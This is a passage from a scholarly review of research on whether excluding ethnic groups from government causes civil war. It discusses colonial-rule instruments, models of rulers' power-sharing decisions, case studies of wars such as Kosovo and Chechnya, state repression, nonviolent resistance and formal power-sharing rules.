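| They exclude 80 of the dangerous groups and 20 of the docile ones | 8.4% | 1.8% | 4.7 |
| They buy off 80 of the dangerous groups and exclude 80 of the docile ones | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.9 |

A doubling of risk can look like a near-fivefold increase or like no effect at all. Statistical controls help only if they capture what the ruler knows. For example, a president may know that a general has been stockpiling rifles, which no worldwide data set will record.

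### Using colonial rule as a natural experiment

Economists and political scientists cannot assign cabinet seats to ethnic groups at random, so they look for an instrument, something in the world that brings some groups into government and keeps others out somewhat as a lottery would. The instrument must have no other connection with war. Researchers then measure how much it changes inclusion and how much it changes the risk of war, and attribute the change in risk to the change in inclusion.

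*Who Inherits the State* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman 2016) bases its instrument for exclusion on a difference between British and French colonial rule. French administrators concentrated power at the centre of the colony and sidelined traditional rulers, while the British more often governed through these rulers and let them keep their authority. At independence, leaders of remote groups in British colonies therefore had a fair chance of entering the national government, while those in French colonies had to compete from a much weaker position. The paper measures remoteness by distance from the coast.

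The equation for inclusion has the form

$$\text{inclusion}=a+b\,D+c\,B+d\,(D\times B)+\dots$$

where $D$ is the group's distance from the coast and $B$ is 1 for a British colony and 0 for a French one. The instrument is the last term. Inland groups may differ from coastal ones for a hundred reasons, and British colonies from French ones, and $b$ and $c$ absorb both differences. The design needs only that distance affects inclusion differently in the two empires, and that it does not affect war differently for any other reason.

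A made-up example shows how the estimate works.

| | French, coast | French, inland | British, coast | British, inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in the first government | 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Groups that later fight | 10% | 18% | 10% | 12% |

Inland groups are 40 percentage points less likely than coastal groups to be in government in French colonies and 10 points less likely in British ones, a difference of 30 points. They are also 8 points more likely to fight in French colonies and 2 points more likely in British ones, a difference of 6 points. Dividing 6 by 30 gives 0.2, so being in government lowers a group's chance of fighting by 20 percentage points.

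The actual study covered 167 groups in former colonies in Africa and Asia. It used a bivariate probit, which estimates equations for inclusion and conflict together and allows their unmeasured causes to be correlated. The estimated pacifying effect of inclusion was larger than in a plain regression. The table above shows that this pattern is expected if rulers buy off dangerous groups, and Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022) draw that conclusion from the same design in *Endogenizing Governmental Power Sharing and Its Effect on Civil War*. In their view, concern about selection by rulers should increase confidence that exclusion matters.

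### McAlexander's objection and the reply

The political scientist Richard McAlexander challenged the first step in 2020. He reasoned that if the British method of rule helped remote groups into government, it should have helped them most in the British colonies that used it most. He measured its use by the share of a colony's court cases that went to customary courts, and found the opposite of what the 2016 study implied. He attributed the difference between the empires to policies adopted during decolonisation.

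In their 2022 reply, *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace*, Wucherpfennig and Cederman point out that a colony's average cannot show which of its groups the British ruled through chiefs. They also argue that remoteness was itself a reason for using chiefs. Across 15 former British colonies, the correlation between the share of customary court cases and the population's distance from the coast is 0.66. Adjusting for the court cases therefore removes part of the effect of distance that McAlexander wanted to measure.

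Both points seem right, but they help the 2016 study less than they appear to. When Wucherpfennig and Cederman corrected for the second problem, the extent of indirect rule no longer had any discernible influence on the effect of distance. This removes the contrary evidence but doesn't support the study's claim. Their better argument is that the original claim concerned the kind of indirect rule. Both empires used intermediaries, but the British relied on rulers with traditional authority, while the French appointed people for their loyalty.

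Müller-Crepon's *Continuity or Change* (2020) provides independent evidence that the British governed less directly than the French. He traced 124 West African polities through the colonial period and found that after 30 years their lines of succession were only half as likely to have survived under France as under Britain. The empires therefore differed long before decolonisation. That does not rule out McAlexander's suggestion, because they could still have treated particular groups differently at the end. If officials handing over power favoured groups that they expected to cause trouble, the instrument would be subject to the same selection that it is supposed to remove.

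### What the 2022 figures support

In a new test on 111 African groups, Wucherpfennig and Cederman replaced distance from the coast with whether a group had formed a state before colonial rule, using Paine's data. They expected the British to have preserved such groups' institutions and the French to have undermined them.

| Estimate (probit scale) | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of inclusion on conflict, plain model | −0.162 | 0.332 |
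| Effect of inclusion on conflict, corrected model | −1.360 | 0.530 |
| Instrument's effect on inclusion, estimated alone | 1.449 | 0.655 |
| Instrument's effect on inclusion, corrected model | 1.030 | 0.689 |

If a group would have a 30 per cent chance of conflict when excluded, a coefficient of −0.162 would lower that to about 25 per cent if the group were in government, and one of −1.360 would lower it to about 3 per cent. Only the second estimate is statistically different from zero, but its 95 per cent interval would put the included group's risk anywhere between 0.2 and 20 per cent.

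The problem is in the last row, where the instrument's coefficient in the corrected model is only one and a half times its standard error. That is too little to rule out that the instrument had no influence on who entered government. For simpler linear models, a common rule of thumb is that the square of that ratio should exceed 10. Here it is about 2.2, or 4.9 when the inclusion equation is estimated alone. Wucherpfennig and Cederman stress that groups with a precolonial state were significantly more likely to gain office in former British colonies but not in former French ones. But the method requires the advantage to be reliably larger in one empire than in the other, and in the corrected model it is not.

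If the instrument is so weak, something else must be producing the large estimate. A bivariate probit assumes that the unmeasured causes of inclusion and conflict follow a joint normal distribution, which lets it return an estimate even without an instrument, as Wucherpfennig acknowledges in a footnote to *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*. Some of the jump from −0.162 to −1.360 may come from that assumption. The pair call the result preliminary because of the small sample. It agrees in direction with the 2016 study, which used more groups and a different instrument, but it is too fragile to add much.

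### Other routes from British rule to war

Even a strong instrument would fail if British rule affected war by some route other than who entered government. The models allow for a general difference between the empires, but not for one that affected inland groups, or groups with a precolonial state, differently from other groups.

*The colonial origins of ethnic warfare* (Lange, Jeong and Amasyali, 2021) compares British and French colonial policies that recognised communities separately. The British recorded an average of 3.2 types of communal category in their censuses, against 1.3 for the French. They taught primary pupils in several vernaculars in 59 per cent of their colonies (4 per cent for the French) and guaranteed selected communities seats in the legislature in 52 per cent (17 per cent). Guaranteed seats, which favoured some communities over others, were associated with higher odds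 of ethnic civil war, especially soon after independence. A newly independent British colony had about 3.4 times the odds of a French one, though the interval runs from 1.1 to 10.7 and the gap closed after roughly 26 years.

Another of their results bears on the assumption. In most of their models, indirect rule was associated with less ethnic war, as the 2016 argument would predict. If it worked by bringing groups into government, its effect should have shrunk once they held constant the share of the population excluded from power, but the estimate hardly changed. Perhaps local self-rule itself calmed people, whoever sat in the cabinet, or perhaps a national percentage is too coarse to show what happened to particular groups.

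The economists Ali and Fjeldstad found further differences when they compared people on either side of the borders between English-speaking and French-speaking African countries. Those on the English-speaking side were less likely to describe themselves in national rather than ethnic terms, and evidence on taxation, security and the power of chiefs suggested that states were weaker there. State weakness matters most to groups far from the capital, so it could easily change how distance affects war.

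Some of these routes would bias the estimate against the grievance view. If British rule left inland groups facing weaker states, those groups should have fought more, and the 2016 estimate would be too small. France's readiness to send troops to its former colonies would also make the estimate too small, because the prospect of those troops would have kept remote and excluded groups quiet for reasons unrelated to their exclusion. Wucherpfennig and Cederman make a similar argument about groups with a precolonial state, whose institutions might have helped them to mobilise. To check whether such groups were peaceful only because they were richer, they also added a measure of how much of their land suits agriculture, and the results held.

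In *Legacies of British Rule*, Lange traces many nationalist civil wars in former British colonies to the combination of British rule with a large, long-standing precolonial state, which is close to the pairing used as an instrument in 2022. He argues that officials in such places commonly tried to build a nation around the dominant community after independence and excluded smaller ones. If so, the dominant group was included at the expense of its neighbours. When the neighbours rebel, the dominant group looks peaceful by comparison, and the method counts this as an effect of its own inclusion in government. Wucherpfennig and Cederman looked for a related problem by separating groups that lived alongside a precolonial state from those that did not. They found no sign that the British had treated the former differently than the French had, but with 111 groups a moderate difference would be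 easy to miss.

### Modelling the ruler's decision

In *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, Wucherpfennig tries to model the selection itself instead of looking for an instrument. In his model, the government first decides whether to share power with a group, and then the group decides whether to fight. He and his co-authors reworked this work as a chapter of their 2022 book, *The Strategic Logic of Governmental Power Sharing and Civil War*.

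Let the whole state be worth 1, $p$ be the group's chance of winning a war, $c$ each side's cost of fighting, $x$ the share of power on offer, and $\Omega$ the credibility of the offer, from 0 for a worthless promise to 1 for a certain one. (A further term, for the reputation a government may gain by fighting, is left out here.) An excluded group fights if $p>c$. An included group fights if

$$p > c+\Omega x.$$

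Suppose a government and an ethnic group are dividing power worth 1 in total, and fighting would reduce each side's expected payoff by 0.1. The government offers the group a share worth 0.4. A group with a 40 per cent chance of winning expects 0.3 from war, so it accepts the offer if it fully trusts the government. The government then keeps 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 it would expect from fighting. If the group thinks there is only an even chance that the government will keep its word, the offer is worth 0.2 to the group and it would fight anyway, so the government might as well exclude it.

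In this model, unlike in Paine's account, a group is equally strong inside and outside government, and rulers exclude strong groups because nobody can enforce promises. The model predicts that rulers will exclude weak groups because they can, buy off groups of moderate strength by including them, and exclude very strong groups where institutions are too weak to make promises credible.

Wucherpfennig then estimated the government's decision and the group's decision together, using 29,734 yearly observations of a group and its government between 1946 and 2017. A conflict began in 221 of them. He measured strength by the group's population relative to that of the groups in power, and credibility by a seven-point rating of how far other institutions constrain the executive. The method assumes that the government considers the group's likely response to each option. It also allows unmeasured influences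 on the government's choice to be correlated with those on the group's.

Where executives faced strong constraints, larger groups were steadily more likely to be in government. Where constraints were weak, the chance of inclusion rose with group size until the group was about as large as the rest of the government combined, then fell. On balance, governments tended to include the groups that could threaten them. Power sharing reduced conflict, and an ordinary regression understated the reduction by almost 20 per cent. The results held without the former British and French colonies on which the colonial test relied.

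The correction is much smaller than the colonial studies suggest, and it is the more believable result on causation. Selection by rulers exists, but worldwide it is modest and probably makes exclusion look slightly less dangerous than it is. However, the estimate depends on the model being roughly right. The model uses population to measure military strength, but population is a poor guide, as Syria's small, well-armed Alawite minority shows. It includes only one challenger at a time, although a concession to one group may encourage others. It also counts a bloodless coup as peaceful power sharing, so it cannot capture the trade-off between the risk of war and the risk of a coup.

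### Evidence that would settle the question

All the tests of selection by rulers use EPR to identify who was in government, so they cannot resolve the doubt about its list of groups. Wucherpfennig and Cederman also worked on nearly all of them. A better test would start from AMAR's groups and use dated records of ministers and senior officers to work out who held power, with the coding done by researchers who do not know which groups later fought. Morelli and colleagues have shown with cabinet seats in 14 African countries that part of this is feasible. If the odds ratio stayed near 3 with the quiet groups added, Fearon's objection would be much weaker. If it fell towards 1, the 2010 result would be largely an artefact of the list.

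Hindsight in the coding is easier to deal with, because each release of EPR was coded before later wars began. The first release covers the years to 2005, and its coders could not have known about the wars in Syria or Mali. Later releases stop in 2013 and 2017. Researchers could use the last codes in each release to predict onsets over the next few years, then compare the odds ratio with the one for the years the coders already knew about. The prediction windows would have to be short, because the test that used groups' status in 1992 to predict conflicts up to 2005 lost most of its power as groups' status changed.

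Rulers may exclude the groups they expect to rebel, so testing whether exclusion causes war requires changes in power that no ruler chose. The natural death of a president comes closest. When Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, died in 1978, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded him in Kenya, and the timing did not depend on anyone's forecast of rebellion. Researchers could compare groups that lost office after such deaths with groups whose leaders stayed in place. Because the successor still decides which ministers to keep, the comparison should follow the dead president's group, not every group the successor dismisses.

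The obstacle is that war is rare. If a secure partner in government has a 1.7 per cent chance of rebelling within five years and exclusion triples it to 5 per cent, a study would need about 460 groups on each side of the comparison to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Natural deaths in office have probably supplied far fewer. Researchers could manage with fewer groups by also counting more frequent events, such as coup attempts, armed clashes with fewer than 25 deaths and the formation of rebel organisations, but they would then learn more about the first steps towards civil war than about war itself.

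## Why most excluded groups never rebel

Even if exclusion causes some wars, most excluded groups go decades without rebelling. Lindemann (2011), in *Ethnic exclusion and the puzzle of diverging conflict trajectories*, lists groups whose leaders spent long periods outside government without taking up arms, including the Luo in Kenya, the Malinke in Guinea, Hindus in Bangladesh, the Ahmadis in Pakistan and the Roma in Slovakia. He also names six Latin American countries whose governments excluded indigenous peoples. Rebellion followed in Peru, Guatemala and Mexico but not in Chile, Paraguay or Ecuador.

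Several things must happen before an excluded group goes to war. Members of the group must organise and make demands. The government must refuse, or respond in a way that persuades moderates that talking is pointless. Some members must then form an armed organisation, and it must survive long enough to fight. If each step happened three times in ten, fewer than one group in a hundred would reach war. So exclusion could make one step much more likely and still rarely lead to war.

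### Fifteen wars traced step by step

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025), published in *Perspectives on Politics*, traces these steps in 15 wars. It uses the EPR data to find every excluded group that a rebel organisation first represented in a major civil war between 1991 and 2021. A major war is one that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year and at least 1,000 in total. The paper leaves out groups that had already fought before 1991, such as the Moro in the Philippines, in order to study how a first war begins. That rule removes four cases and leaves nearly four-fifths of the major wars of this kind since 1990.

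For each war, they searched histories, news reports and human rights reports for two things that the grievance theory requires. First, the group had to mobilise over its exclusion, meaning that its members made collective demands on the state, for instance through protests, petitions or manifestos, and referred explicitly to their lack of power. The demands had to spread beyond a few leaders, though mass protest was not necessary. Second, the government had to reject the demands before the war, by refusing reform, repressing the group, or making offers it did not keep. If either was missing, something other than grievance over exclusion had probably started the war.

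The test for rejection was easy to pass. Governments often make offers before a war, and it is hard to judge afterwards whether they meant them. The researchers acknowledge that an offer was unlikely to disprove the theory unless the group had entered a power-sharing government. Support for the theory therefore depends mostly on the evidence of mobilisation, and on whether mobilisation came before the fighting.

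| Order of events | Groups |
|---|---|
| Mobilisation over exclusion, then repression without concessions, then war | Albanians in Kosovo, Fur in Sudan, Armenians in Azerbaijan, Adibasi Janajati (indigenous peoples) in Nepal, Banyamulenge Tutsi in Zaire, Murle in South Sudan |
| Mobilisation over exclusion, then a mixture of concessions and force, then war | Chechens in Russia, Abkhazians in Georgia, Serbs in Bosnia |
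| Armed conflict, then exclusion, then further war | Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks in Afghanistan, Hutu in Rwanda, Lari/Bakongo in Congo-Brazzaville, Sunni Arabs in Iraq |

### Repression that recruits rebels

In six of the nine wars that fit the theory, the government made no concessions and attacked members of the excluded ethnic group whether or not they had opposed the state.

In Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority, Albanians held mass protests in the capital, Pristina, in 1981. The authorities killed at least 57 people, and over the next eight years they arrested or questioned more than 500,000, about half of the adult Albanian population. Many of the people who later founded the Kosovo Liberation Army went to prison in or after 1981.

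War did not begin until 1998, however, and for most of the 1990s Kosovo's Albanians ran their own schools and clinics and followed leaders who rejected violence. Repression helps explain who founded the rebel army, but not why the war came 17 years after the protests. Part of the reason is that the state collapsed in neighboring Albania in 1997 and looters emptied its army depots, which gave the rebels cheap weapons.

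Indiscriminate violence can create rebels by making people want revenge and by making it dangerous to stay at home, even for those who want no part in politics. After mobs attacked Armenians in the Azerbaijani city of Sumgait in 1988, many Armenians believed that a new genocide had begun and that they could no longer live under Azerbaijani rule. During an operation in Nepal in late 1995, police carried out random arrests, torture, rape and killings in districts with many indigenous people. The Maoists, who were about to start their insurgency, gained supporters there.

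Governments use this kind of repression even though it so often backfires. One explanation is that many lack coercive capacity, the ability to find and stop armed opponents without attacking the people around them. Nepal's government relied on badly equipped police with no training in counterinsurgency, in districts it barely controlled. Sudan's government armed Arab militias to fight in Darfur and let them act with impunity, and in Zaire militias from rival ethnic groups did most of the killing. Seven of the nine governments had relatively low coercive capacity. This fits Fearon and Laitin's argument that weak states are prone to war. In these cases, weakness also led governments to treat a whole group as the enemy, which added to the group's grievances, an effect Fearon and Laitin did not stress.

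The cases don't fit the theory neatly. Nepal's Maoist leaders came from the dominant Hindu groups, though many of their fighters came from indigenous peoples. According to several sources, Rwanda's government orchestrated the Banyamulenge rebellion. In both wars, grievance may better explain why people joined than who decided to start the fighting.

### Concessions mixed with force

In the other three wars that fit the theory, the government neither satisfied the group nor suppressed it. Chechnya is the clearest example. In 1991 Boris Yeltsin, then president of the Russian part of the Soviet Union, supported the Chechen separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev as an ally against the old Communist elite. When Dudayev declared full independence that November, Yeltsin proclaimed martial law and flew in paratroopers. But the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, ordered the army to stay neutral, and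 the Russian troops surrendered without a fight. Chechnya ran its own affairs until Russia invaded in late 1994.

Yeltsin's early support helped Dudayev build a movement, and the failed show of force gave Chechens a reason to fight but left them able to do so. Georgia treated Abkhazia similarly. It rejected the Abkhazians' declaration of independence but agreed to a deal that gave them a majority of seats in the regional parliament, although they were less than a fifth of the region's people. The deal then collapsed amid fighting among Georgians.

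Calling these wars rebellions is slightly misleading, because government troops invaded a territory that largely ran itself. In Bosnia, the Serbs had the support of the Yugoslav army, which was far stronger than the new state's lightly armed police. Explanations that assume a weak group and an oppressive government fit that war badly.

All three wars took place as communist states were breaking up, so the collapse may have mattered more than the mixture of concessions and force. The researchers reply that similar government behaviour preceded earlier rebellions in Myanmar and Iraqi Kurdistan. That is reasonable, but they have not looked for governments that behaved just as inconsistently and still avoided war.

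### Wars that produced the exclusion

In the remaining six cases, the war began before the group was excluded. In Afghanistan, Tajik and Uzbek leaders gained power and Pashtuns lost it when rebels took Kabul in 1992. The Taliban, a mainly Pashtun movement, formed two years later in Kandahar, largely in response to local disorder. In September 1996 the Taliban captured Kabul, and the Tajik and Uzbek forces retreated north and kept fighting. A data set can record this as two excluded groups starting rebellions, although the same war had continued with government and rebels changing places.

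Hutu politicians ran Rwanda until 1994, when a Tutsi-led rebel army won the civil war after the genocide. More than a million Hutu fled to Zaire, including much of the defeated army with its officers and heavy weapons. Within months, that army was raiding Rwanda. The Hutu were by then an excluded group, but their soldiers had been at war since 1990.

Iraq is more debatable. The researchers date Sunni exclusion from late 2004, when the main Sunni party left the cabinet, more than a year after the insurgency began. But the American-led occupation had already dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs in May 2003, and many Sunnis saw both orders as aimed at them. If those orders count as exclusion, Sunnis were excluded before most of the insurgency. Sunnis also feared future Shia domination, which the researchers leave out because the theory concerns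 the power a group actually holds.

Three of the six cases of reverse causation come from one Afghan war, so six out of 15 overstates the independent evidence for it. But leaving out groups that had fought before 1991 probably made such cases rarer, because groups that have already fought are more likely to have lost power through war.

The researchers also reran the statistical model from the 2013 book *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* without the doubtful cases, and the link between exclusion and war became somewhat weaker but remained significant. This is reassuring about those six cases, but the 15 wars are only 23 per cent of the comparable wars since 1946, and about 50 earlier ones remain unchecked. If four in ten of all onsets among excluded groups were reversed, removing them would cut an odds ratio of 3.4 to about 2, which is still a sizeable effect.

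### Groups that could have fought but did not

All 15 groups went to war, so the study cannot show whether the same events also happen to excluded groups that stay at peace. *Repression and refuge* (Lindemann and Wimmer 2018) includes both kinds of group. It examines 58 excluded groups that lived close together in poor countries and made up a substantial part of the population. These groups had a motive to rebel and many of the usual advantages for doing so, but only 25 of them fought.

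They compared the groups using qualitative comparative analysis, recording whether each factor was present in each case and looking for combinations associated with rebellion. This method suits the idea that rebellion requires both a trigger and underlying conditions that make it possible.

They found that the groups that fought had gone through the same sequence of events. The state responded to early protests with indiscriminate violence, and opponents had a refuge, inside or outside the country, where they could organise an armed force. The violence gave people a reason to fight, and the refuge made it possible to survive. The result therefore supports both the grievance view and the opportunity view, and suggests that neither explains war without the other.

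The method's result can depend on how a single group is coded, because with 58 cases and five added factors, some combinations appear in only a few groups. Whether violence was "indiscriminate" is also a judgement, and a historian may describe a massacre differently if they know it led to a war.

### The Kurds of Turkey and Syria

Lindemann's earlier paper shows that whether an excluded group rebels depends heavily on the state. The Turkish and Syrian governments both kept Kurdish leaders out of power. In Turkey, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began a rebellion in 1984 that lasted for decades. In Syria, no comparable rebellion occurred between 1970 and 2005, the period the paper covers.

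Lindemann expects rebellion to be more likely where the ruling elite is divided, because the state looks vulnerable and dissidents can find allies inside it. He also expects it to be more likely where the security forces or the ruling party do not reach every village, because organisers can work unseen. Turkey's state had weakened in the late 1970s, and the PKK received ample foreign support from the early 1980s. In Syria, the Assad government had an extremely strong security apparatus, and the Kurds had no foreign backers. The PKK was better organised than the Syrian Kurdish parties, but Lindemann thinks this was mostly because it had better opportunities.

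The comparison is convincing evidence that opportunity matters, but the two cases affected each other. Syria's government sheltered the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, until 1998, which helped Turkey's Kurds to rebel. It also directed some of its own Kurds' anger toward Turkey, and many Syrian Kurds fought there instead of at home.

Later events fit Lindemann's explanation fairly well. In 2004 Syrian forces killed dozens of people, mostly Kurds, when unrest spread from the city of Qamishli, and no lasting rebellion followed. In 2012, with the government fighting for its survival elsewhere, Kurdish forces took over much of the north-east. The violence of 2004 shows why a study of wars alone is a poor guide to the effects of repression. It would leave out every massacre that frightened people out of rebelling.

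### Does state violence come before rebellion?

In *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War*, Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2019) tested the role of repression worldwide. They used data on the ethnic identity of victims in campaigns from 1989 to 2013 in which governments deliberately killed civilians. They counted a group as targeted in a given year if government forces killed at least half of the group's victims as part of ethnic profiling. They then tested whether a war began in the group's name the following year, controlling for the group's size, access to power and history of conflict, and for its country's income and population. The analysis covered 14,522 group-years and left out ruling groups.

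| Group at peace | Yearly chance of a low-intensity conflict, without targeting | With targeting in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conflict | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Earlier conflict | 2.3% | 2.1% |

State killing was associated with a fivefold increase in the risk of rebellion among groups that had never fought, but made almost no difference among groups that had. Cederman and colleagues argue that violence changes people's loyalties most the first time. By the second war, most people have already chosen a side and rebel organisations have their own ways of finding recruits. In Sri Lanka, anti-Tamil riots in 1983 brought a rush of recruits to several small armed groups, but the Tamil Tigers later dominated the rebellion and limited the number they took in.

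The effect of state killing also seems to depend on group size. Cederman and colleagues found it mainly in larger groups, which have more potential fighters and are better able to organise. Even among targeted groups with no earlier conflict, more than 95 per cent saw no war begin the next year.

State violence may also precede war without causing it, because governments may attack groups they already expect to rebel. Cederman and colleagues say their data cannot rule this out. Measuring the violence a year before the war does not fully solve the problem. Rebels may have been ambushing police for months without reaching the 25-death threshold, and a later massacre would still appear to come before the rebellion.

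Exclusion still raised the risk in the model that included state violence, but only modestly. A group with a yearly risk of 1.3 per cent when in government would have a risk of about 2 per cent when excluded. If governments mostly kill members of excluded groups, some of the effect of exclusion works through that killing, and a model that holds the killing constant leaves out that part of the effect. The shorter period and different method may also explain why the estimate is smaller than in the 2010 study.

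In the dissertation *Escalating Ethnic Conflict*, the political scientist Lasse Lykke Rørbæk found that ethnic exclusion is associated with more state violence in a country, and that this violence is associated with more armed resistance. If much of the danger comes from state violence, better-trained police and limits on the army could prevent some wars even where rulers refuse to share power.

### Demands that stay peaceful

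Exclusion could raise the risk of war by producing more disputes or by making disputes more likely to turn violent. If 30 per cent of excluded groups and 10 per cent of included groups demand independence, and a fifth of the demands in each category lead to war, then 6 per cent of excluded groups and 2 per cent of included groups fight. The same percentages fight if 20 per cent of both kinds of group demand independence, but war follows 30 per cent of the demands by excluded groups and 10 per cent of those by included groups. Researchers who count only wars cannot distinguish between these two cases.

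Political scientists have studied separatist conflict in two steps, using data on more than 750 groups. They first estimated how exclusion and the loss of regional autonomy relate to the start of a peaceful separatist claim, whether made in the streets or through parties and parliaments. Then, among the groups that had made such a claim, they estimated how the same two grievances relate to escalation into civil war. They argue that exclusion and lost autonomy can contribute to both steps but do not matter equally at each, partly because they give people different reasons to mobilise and governments different ways to make amends.

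A group that has lost its own parliament has an obvious demand, which the government can meet by restoring the parliament. A group without ministers might ask for a share of the cabinet instead of a separate state. A government that wants to prevent separatist wars therefore needs to know which complaint it faces and whether the dispute has already started. The study design does not cover groups that want to take over the central government, the cases where rulers' fear of coups matters most.

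### Nonviolent resistance

Excluded groups can resist without rebelling, by striking, marching, boycotting or refusing to pay taxes. When this works, it does not appear in data on civil war. African Americans in the southern United States won voting rights largely through such methods, with help from white allies elsewhere in the country.

According to the usual theory, nonviolence works because it persuades people who have not taken sides. A sit-in and a bomb can both close a bridge, but onlookers are more likely to accept the sit-in as legitimate. The political scientists Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts argued that this advantage depends on the protesters' ethnic group. According to the online foreign policy magazine Inkstick, they found that nonviolent movements drawn from dominant ethnic groups were roughly 20 per cent more likely to succeed than violent ones, but that movements of ethnic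 minorities had no such advantage. The American public radio programme The World (2021) reported their explanation that minorities do not gain the same legitimacy from protesting peacefully.

Excluded groups appear to lower their chances of success by choosing violence. Bivens and Thurber (2026), in *Resistance is Not Futile*, tested this again with new data that record how the ethnic make-up of each campaign changes over time. They found that minorities did better with nonviolent methods than with violent ones, although campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups.

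Both results can hold because one compares excluded groups with privileged ones, while the other compares nonviolent with armed campaigns by excluded groups. Suppose nonviolent campaigns succeed half the time for privileged groups and 30 per cent of the time for excluded ones, while armed campaigns by excluded groups succeed 20 per cent of the time. Nonviolence then works much less well for excluded groups than for privileged ones, but it is still their best choice. Bivens and Thurber say that earlier studies often missed this because they overlooked how ethnicity affects the success of armed campaigns and the role of coalitions of several ethnic groups.

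The disagreement with Manekin and Mitts over whether minorities gain from nonviolence is real, though, and better coding may not settle it, because groups choose their methods partly according to what they expect to work. A group facing a government that hesitates to shoot is more likely both to march and to win, so nonviolence could look more effective than it is. If groups instead turn to peaceful protest mainly where the army is too strong to fight, its advantage would be understated.

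Governments also influence whether groups choose violence or nonviolent protest. In *Ethnic exclusion and civil resistance campaigns*, Rørbæk (2019) argues that large opposition campaigns are more likely to be violent where a larger share of the population is excluded on ethnic grounds. He expects such governments to answer political demands with violence, which makes peaceful protest more dangerous and less likely to succeed. The groups that would gain most from nonviolent protest may therefore live under the governments least willing to tolerate it.

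### What a comparison with peaceful groups would need

All nine wars that fit the theory in the 15-case study came after the government had rejected a group's demands, but this is weak evidence of how likely rejection is to lead to war. Suppose, similarly, that ten groups rebelled after suffering indiscriminate violence. If ten other groups suffered the same violence and stayed at peace, half of the victimised groups rebelled, but if 190 others did, only 5 per cent rebelled. Studying only the ten rebellions would not reveal which was true.

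Researchers would therefore need to choose groups without regard to whether they later rebelled. The 58 groups studied by Lindemann and Wimmer are a good start because 33 stayed peaceful, but all 58 had a high risk of rebellion. A fuller sample would add small, scattered and poorly organised groups, including some that never made a demand, because leaving out inactive groups can hide an effect of exclusion.

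For every group in the sample, the researchers would have to date each step: the loss or denial of power, the first collective demand, the government's response, the first killing and the formation of an armed organisation. They would need to record clashes below the 25-death threshold too, or they could not tell whether repression came before the fighting or during it. They should also apply the same definition of indiscriminate violence to peaceful groups as to rebels. As when coding access to power, the coders should not know which groups later fought.

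Researchers could then compare each group that began a war with excluded groups that had reached the same step in the same year but were still at peace. If a government's response decides the outcome, the groups that fought should have met more indiscriminate violence or more broken promises than the others. If opportunity decides it, governments should have treated both sets of groups similarly, and the groups that fought should more often have had a refuge, foreign support or a weak state to fight. The peaceful cases would be the hardest to document, because journalists and historians write far less about a protest that led to nothing than about one that started a war.

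## Whether sharing power prevents civil war

If exclusion makes rebellion more likely, admitting a group to government should reduce the risk, but perhaps not by the same amount. The 2010 study's odds ratio of 3.4 does not measure how one group's risk changes when its leaders gain office. A group that enters government after decades of exclusion may still remember repression and have an armed organisation, and its arrival gives the existing partners a new rival.

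A government can also promise posts without handing them over. Fiji's 1997 constitution required the prime minister to invite every party with at least a tenth of the seats in the lower house into the cabinet. After the 2001 election, Prime Minister Laisenia Qarase, whose party had mainly indigenous Fijian support, kept the Labour Party, which most Indo-Fijians supported, out of the cabinet. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that he had violated the constitution. In Switzerland, by contrast, the main parties have long governed together although no rule requires them to.

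### Rules and practice

Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) tested in *Power-sharing* whether formal rules prevent war by getting leaders to share power in practice. Their data on rules cover 1975 to 2010. Five indicators concern inclusion: a compulsory grand coalition, a mutual veto, reserved executive posts, reserved seats in parliament and a requirement that the army be representative. Six more concern the regions, including whether these raise taxes, run schools and elect their own governments. To measure practice, the researchers used the 2014 release of EPR to calculate the share of a country's groups with leaders in government, counting it as zero if one group ruled alone. Their sample has 4,104 country-years.

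They estimated one equation for how much the rules change practice and another for how much rules and practice each predict war. Multiplying the effect of rules on practice by the effect of practice on war gives the part of the rules' effect on war that comes from changing practice. The rest is the direct effect, which could arise, for instance, if a promise of future seats calms a group before anyone takes them up.

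The rules did change practice. For each additional point on an index of inclusive rules, which runs from about zero to just over seven, the share of a country's groups in government was nine percentage points higher. The table gives the estimates for war on the probit scale, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means more conflict.

| Type of conflict | Formal rules, holding practice constant | Share of groups in government |
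|---|---|---|
| All ethnic conflicts | 0.02 (0.05) | −0.02 (0.13) |
| Partners in government fight each other | 0.02 (0.08) | 1.14 (0.34) |
| An excluded group fights for control of the government | 0.03 (0.09) | −0.62 (0.22) |

Formal power-sharing rules had no detectable effect of their own. Sharing power in practice made war with excluded groups less likely and war between governing partners more likely, and these effects cancelled out in the total. In a country with average risks, raising the share of groups in government from 30 per cent, the sample average, to 60 per cent lowers the yearly chance of war with an excluded group from about 0.85 to 0.5 per cent, but raises the chance of war between partners from about 0.37 to nearly 1 per cent. Bormann and colleagues also report that going from none of the rules to all of them raises the chance of infighting by 0.023 percentage points and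 lowers the chance of war with excluded groups by 0.017. Those figures look far too small beside the coefficients, which are the better guide.

Part of the trade-off follows from how the two kinds of war are defined. Partners in government can't fight each other if only one group governs, and excluded groups can't rebel if every group is included. The estimates for the two kinds of war rest on only 15 and 35 conflicts.

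The estimated effect of zero on all ethnic conflicts is weaker evidence against power sharing than it looks, because the margin of error is wide. An ethnic conflict began in about 3 per cent of country-years. Within the margin of error, moving from one-group rule to a government of all groups could halve that figure or raise it by two-thirds.

To check the order of cause and effect, the researchers also tested whether sharing power in practice has its effects through formal rules, instead of the reverse. Practice still had its effects, but almost none of them came through the rules, so informal sharing seems to matter as much as sharing that a constitution requires. This test cannot show that rules create the practice, because leaders who already intend to share power may write rules to match. An earlier study by Scott Gates and others found that the rules most reliably linked to peace were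 those that limit what any government may do, such as guarantees of independent courts.

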